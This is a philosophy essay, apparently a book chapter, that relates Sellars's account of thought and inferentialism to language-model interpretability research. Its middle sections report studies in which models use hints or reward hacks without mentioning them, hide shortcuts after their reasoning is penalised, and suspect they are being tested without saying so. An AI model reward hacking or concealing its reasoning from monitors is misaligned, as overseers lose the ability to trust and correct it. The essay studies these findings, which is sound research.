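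On this view, readers supply the meaning of a model's answers, as they would if an ant happened to trace a sentence in the sand. Readers can still learn from the answers, because they usually form true beliefs when they interpret the answers as sensible English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position resembles Chisholm's, though they don't make the comparison. Sellars, who agreed with Chisholm that speech with no thought behind it is only noise, could accept their undemanding notion of intention even for the woman who murmurs at her window. But because he put speech first in the order of knowing, he would allow us to classify a model's sentences by their function before asking what inside the model explains them.

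### Is use within language enough?

Inferentialism, the view that words get their meaning from their role in reasoning, gives a more direct reply. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that models can learn such roles from text. "And" is the easiest case. If a model goes from "It is cold" and "It is wet" to "It is cold and wet", and from that back to each of the first two, it would seem to mean by "and" what we mean.

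Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern. The output of a circuit called an AND gate is on only when both inputs are on, but nobody thinks the circuit has the concept of conjunction. They conclude that "and" has its usual meaning only when it joins sentences that already mean something.

The objection works only if "and" is considered alone. A model connects "and" with thousands of other words, while a circuit has no counterparts of "cold" and "wet". For Sellars, "and" has its role within a whole language, and the role of "red" also includes being a response to red things. A text-only model makes the inferences but lacks this response, which a parrot may have without the inferences. By his standard, the model's use of "red" would be seriously incomplete, and its use of "and" less so. Models that also process images have a partial counterpart of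 the missing response.

Sellars's rules of criticism also have a counterpart in training. People rate a model's answers by how they think it ought to respond, and the model comes to conform without having to know the rules. Some models rate the answers of other models, as children who have learned to talk go on to correct other people. A follower of Brandom may still object that a model which makes a false claim is not obliged to give anyone a reason for it. The model can give one when asked, but it isn't obvious that anyone could hold it responsible if it didn't.

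### Inference or association

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence and so isn't rational. They also hold that thinkers are by nature rational, and conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager 2026), their reason for the first premise is that any beliefs ChatGPT started from would be about patterns in English text, and such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world.

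Gottlieb and colleagues deny that thinkers must be rational, because to be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, and an incorrect inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's reasoning wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil never reasoned, but the pupil presumably gets other things right. Stoljar and Zhang had in mind something that never responds correctly to evidence, and it is less clear that such a thing makes inferences. Stoljar and Zhang's claim about ChatGPT's beliefs looks more vulnerable, since it fails if models represent the world and not only words.

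Gottlieb and colleagues nevertheless doubt that models make inferences. They suggest that models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another. They propose to test this by asking how we can change the step from one thought to the next. Someone who was sick after eating a poisoned fish may feel ill at the smell of fish for years, although she knows that the poison was to blame. Reasons don't remove such an association, but it fades if the smell keeps occurring without the sickness, or if something pleasant starts to accompany it. Gottlieb and colleagues think that training changes models in just these ways. A model that had seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would put "furiously" after "sleep", and would gradually stop doing so if it were then trained on an encyclopedia. Low ratings discourage rude answers much as shocks discourage a dog from leaving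 the yard.

Conversation with a model looks like an exception, since a user can tell the model that it is wrong and explain why. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights, and that its weights don't change during a conversation. But a man with severe amnesia can change his mind when we show him a timetable, even if he forgets it ten minutes later. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might likewise have passing beliefs in its temporary internal states, which do change during a conversation.

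Gottlieb and colleagues don't mention Sellars, but the minds they describe are much like his Humean systems, such as the dog that flees stage smoke and can't be talked out of it. If we tell a language model that the smoke in a theatre comes from a stage machine, it will usually stop advising the audience to leave, so it writes as the dog's owner would. It may have taken the machine as a reason to make an exception, or the word "machine" may only have made "leave" less probable. Its advice would be the same either way, so we can't tell from the advice alone whether it has made an inference.

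## Explaining a model by its words or by its internal states, 2023 to 2026

Someone who wants to know why a model changed its advice about the smoke can look at what else it says, as the Ryleans did with their neighbours. There is often plenty to look at, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Or she can suppose, as Jones did, that something inside the model led to the advice. Jones couldn't look inside anyone, but a model's developers can record the numbers it calculates, change some of them and run the model again.

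Like any methodological behaviourist, she can do this without deciding whether models think. But she has a reason to posit internal states only if the text leaves something unexplained.

### Is a chain of thought thinking out loud?

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as reasoning before it answers. At first, users got one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to a question. Developers then trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought without that instruction. The training mostly rewards correct answers, whatever reasoning comes before them.

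Writing helps because the model can use what it has already written. A model that has to multiply seventeen by six can write down sixty and forty-two, then add them. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all the work in a single pass through its layers.

The reasoning steps a language model writes out look a lot like Sellars's thinking-out-loud, which is candid, spontaneous and addressed to nobody. A reasoning model's chain of thought is a closer match than steps written at a user's request, because those are addressed to the user, while the chain of thought comes before the reply and isn't part of it. Training has shaped the chain of thought, but this need not rule out the comparison, since parents also shape a child's speech. The chain of thought also has a purpose, to get the answer right. But Sellars held that working on a problem is an action made up of shorter thoughts that are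 not actions, so a step such as "six tens are sixty" might still count as thinking-out-loud.

Candour is harder to judge. Sellars avoided defining it as a match between words and a hidden thought, but researchers who study chains of thought use a similar notion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually uses. A verbal behaviourist would reject this definition, because on his view there is no second process for the words to match. But he could accept the usual way of detecting unfaithfulness, which is to look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model may answer "yes" to two questions that can't both have that answer, and give different reasoning for each.

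### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked its written reasoning for a statement that it had used the hint. Across six kinds of hint, such a statement appeared on average in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

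They also trained a model in six settings where the hinted answer was wrong but earned the reward. It learned to choose that answer more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the settings, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

These switches would be unexplained if the models did no reasoning beyond what they wrote. But Chen and colleagues didn't need to look inside the models to learn that the hints mattered, because they could compare the answers with and without them. Omitting a cause also isn't the same as lying. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of the shoppers mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

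One objection is that these hints were too easy. A model can copy "C" without working anything out, so it has nothing to write down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative despite such omissions. When they used hints that took some effort to decode, models nearly always wrote out the decoding.

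Other experiments change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. According to the research surveyed in *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. One of these studies found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, though it tested only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people. Another found that models can appear faithful and still leave out key factors.

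A model's written reasoning is a better guide to how it solves a problem when it can't solve the problem without writing that reasoning out, but newer models depend on it less. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

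### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect. The grader could see the reasoning as well as the solution, so the model could lose marks for writing that it was taking a shortcut.

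Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the results. During training, terms to do with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed that increase and might have concluded that the penalty was working. The model took 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training, and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacking about as often as before.

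This comparison is a good reason to blame the penalty, although the run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model. The reasoning was still useful evidence, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Google normally avoids training against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's explanation that it wants to keep such monitoring possible.

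Parents can run into the same problem. If they scold a girl whenever she says she is about to take a biscuit, she may stop taking biscuits or only stop announcing it. The verbal behaviourist explains the second outcome by positing a switch that silences the girl but leaves her just as ready to speak.

That explanation fits the model less well. A model's readiness to write a word is the probability it gives to that word. The penalty lowered the probability of words about hacking, so it weakened the readiness itself rather than stopping the model from acting on it. A verbal behaviourist might reply that the model would still have reported the shortcut if asked. But a readiness to answer a question nobody asked wouldn't explain how the model came to take the shortcut. We need to know what was happening inside the model to explain that.

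### Planning a rhyme

A model's activations are the lists of numbers that its layers calculate for each token. Researchers often train a second network to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. They call these patterns features and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is strong. The label is a hypothesis, which they test by strengthening or weakening the feature while the model is running and checking whether the output changes as the label implies.

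In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used the internal states of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to explain how it wrote a rhyme. They asked for a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found a feature for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. So although the model produces one token at a time, it had not waited until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. When they suppressed the feature, the model ended the line with "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green".

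A verbal behaviourist could say that the model was ready to write "rabbit", but its next word was "His", and "rabbit" was still several words away. If he allows a readiness to last for a whole line, he is only describing what the model was going to do. The feature helps explain why the model wrote the line, because the researchers could change the feature and get a different line. Jones offered this kind of explanation, but he couldn't have tested it this way.

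Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the experiment on the larger Claude Opus 4.6 without a stock of features. They trained one copy of the model to describe a list of activations in English, and another to recover the numbers from the description alone. If h is the original list, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average list, they scored the pair by

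1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E means the average over many texts. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average list, and a score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Their descriptions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and the line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". So the description identified something that affects the rhyme, but probably not the whole plan.

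Internal evidence can also decide between explanations that fit the same text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model to do a sum with a rigged calculating tool, which returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, which looks like a lie about the tool's result. But it had apparently worked out 491 before it used the tool, and this earlier result influenced its answer more than the tool's did. Deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They checked the account of the earlier calculation with a separate method, which traces how features affect one another.

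### A log of beliefs and desires

Researchers who find a feature for "rabbit" can't tell from it whether the model is planning to write about a rabbit, believes there is one, or has only read the word. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes that researchers interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or finding it probable that it is. We mainly explain people this way, and Chalmers thinks we will probably explain AI this way too. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system, which would record all of another system's relevant attitudes over time.

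A complete log would give Jones everything he wanted, including what someone was thinking at ten past eight. But standing beliefs would be a problem, because someone who is ready to agree that 3,017 is odd, and that 3,019 is too, could fill a log with such beliefs without having had a single thought. Whether a log records thoughts therefore depends largely on which attitudes count as relevant.

In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included in its instructions a line of code under which even numbers earned a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but nearly always gave an even one when the line was included. It never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers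 much more often.

This is better evidence than the rhyme, where the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Here the edit didn't contain the numbers that the model then chose, and the change made sense only if the altered state stood for something like "even numbers lose marks". Such a state is close to a belief. But the result is fragile, because it depended on small details of the instructions and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

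It is hard to check such an entry, because nobody can observe what a model believes and compare it with the log. To study whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that ought to affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions changed too. In one experiment they rewrote test questions to sound like ordinary requests, turning a formal chemistry problem into a message from someone who had "just synthesized" a compound and wanted help with it. The descriptions then mentioned tests less often, or at least no more often. The descriptions also mentioned tests more often when the model was really being tested than in ordinary use. In 7 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of cases, although the model never wrote that it did.

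Physicists test claims about molecules in much the same way, by changing the conditions and checking whether their instruments show what the theory predicts. The method is reasonable, but the instrument in this case missed things. In one set of tests, the text was a better guide than the descriptions, because the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed it. The researchers had sampled only fifty tokens from each long answer, but the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even next to the sentence in which the model stated it.

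### Asking the model

Asking a model what state it is in would be easier, but models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can produce convincing descriptions without having any access to their own states. Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known state into a model and then asking the model about it.

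In one trial, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a "thought", then added the difference to its activations and asked whether it noticed one. It answered that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. When he injected nothing, it reported nothing. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he chose the right layer and strength, and other models did worse. Even the successful answers may include invented details. For instance, the model called the thought "overly intense", which Lindsey could not check.

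He set four conditions for introspection. The model's report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not work out its state from what it has already written, as Dick inferred his thought from the boots he had put on. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not just put it straight into words.

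Lindsey illustrates the last condition by imagining that someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the next word is "love". Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection. A verbal behaviourist would have to call the report true, because he holds that being about to say "love" is thinking about love. Dick might also fail this condition if he had only learned to put "I am thinking that" in front of whatever he was thinking. Anyone who reports her thoughts as Rosenthal suggests, by saying "I think it's raining" instead of "It's raining", might fail it too. Lindsey may therefore be holding models to a standard that many people's reports of their own thoughts don't meet.

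His solution was to ask a question whose answer isn't the injected word. To answer "yes, I notice an injected thought", a model has to do more than say the injected word, "love". He accepts that this is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state. Without trials that left out the injection, a model that always said "yes" would also seem to notice injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a later version in which researchers told the model to expect an injection in half the trials. They separately assessed whether it noticed an injection and whether it named the right word.

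Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a report can depend on an inner state and still be mistaken. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model answered that it was an accident. When he repeated the test but injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activations before the word appeared, it answered that it had meant to say the word, although Lindsey had put it there. The model seems to have used its earlier state, which did represent bread, to infer wrongly that the word was its own.

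He also asked models to copy out a sentence, and told them either to think or not to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums, while copying. Their activations resembled the pattern for aquariums more closely than usual under both instructions, but the resemblance was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums. The copied sentence was the same in both cases, so nobody could have found the difference by reading it.

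Researchers are also training models to describe themselves. An April 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a method for teaching a model to report behaviours it has learned in training. Like Jones with Dick, the trainers can reward a correct report only if they already know what is correct. They have to hope that the model will also report correctly when they don't know the answer.

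### Labels in our own words

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms inside a network completely. Lindsey wrote in his December 2026 update that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within six to eighteen months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor models in everyday use. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

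The translations are partly unreliable because of how the translator is trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries by another model, which they had told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Later training rewards a description for helping to recover the numbers, but doesn't check each claim in it. When given a passage about Korean historical records, the translator named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. It was right about general themes more often than about details. We can catch such errors by checking the passage, but we have nothing similar for checking a claim about what the model believes.

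Still, when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depends more on what the descriptions mean than on their wording. Sellars would have expected this if a description classifies a state by its function.

Labels for features and single neurons can also be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* mentions a feature that researchers had labelled "God". Such a feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, and to some text unrelated to religion. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disagrees and thinks the neuron detects pointy objects. Hindustan Times' *AI models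 may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. He now believes that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

If he is right, the confusion was more in the labels than in the network. But Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that a good label for each neuron would fully explain the network, because a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. "Pointy" may also be only an approximate label, because English may have no word for exactly the shapes the neuron responds to.

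Jones had the same problem when he described the woman's inner episode as the thought that it will rain, since that description is right only to the extent that her state plays the role of that sentence. Someone who calls a thing a rabbit is ready to infer that it is an animal, that it has fur and much else. The researchers showed that a state inside the model at the end of the line about the carrot leads it to finish the next line with "rabbit". They could have called it "the state that brings about a rhyme for 'grab it'", which would claim much less. By labelling it "rabbit", they credit it with many more inferential connections than that experiment tested.
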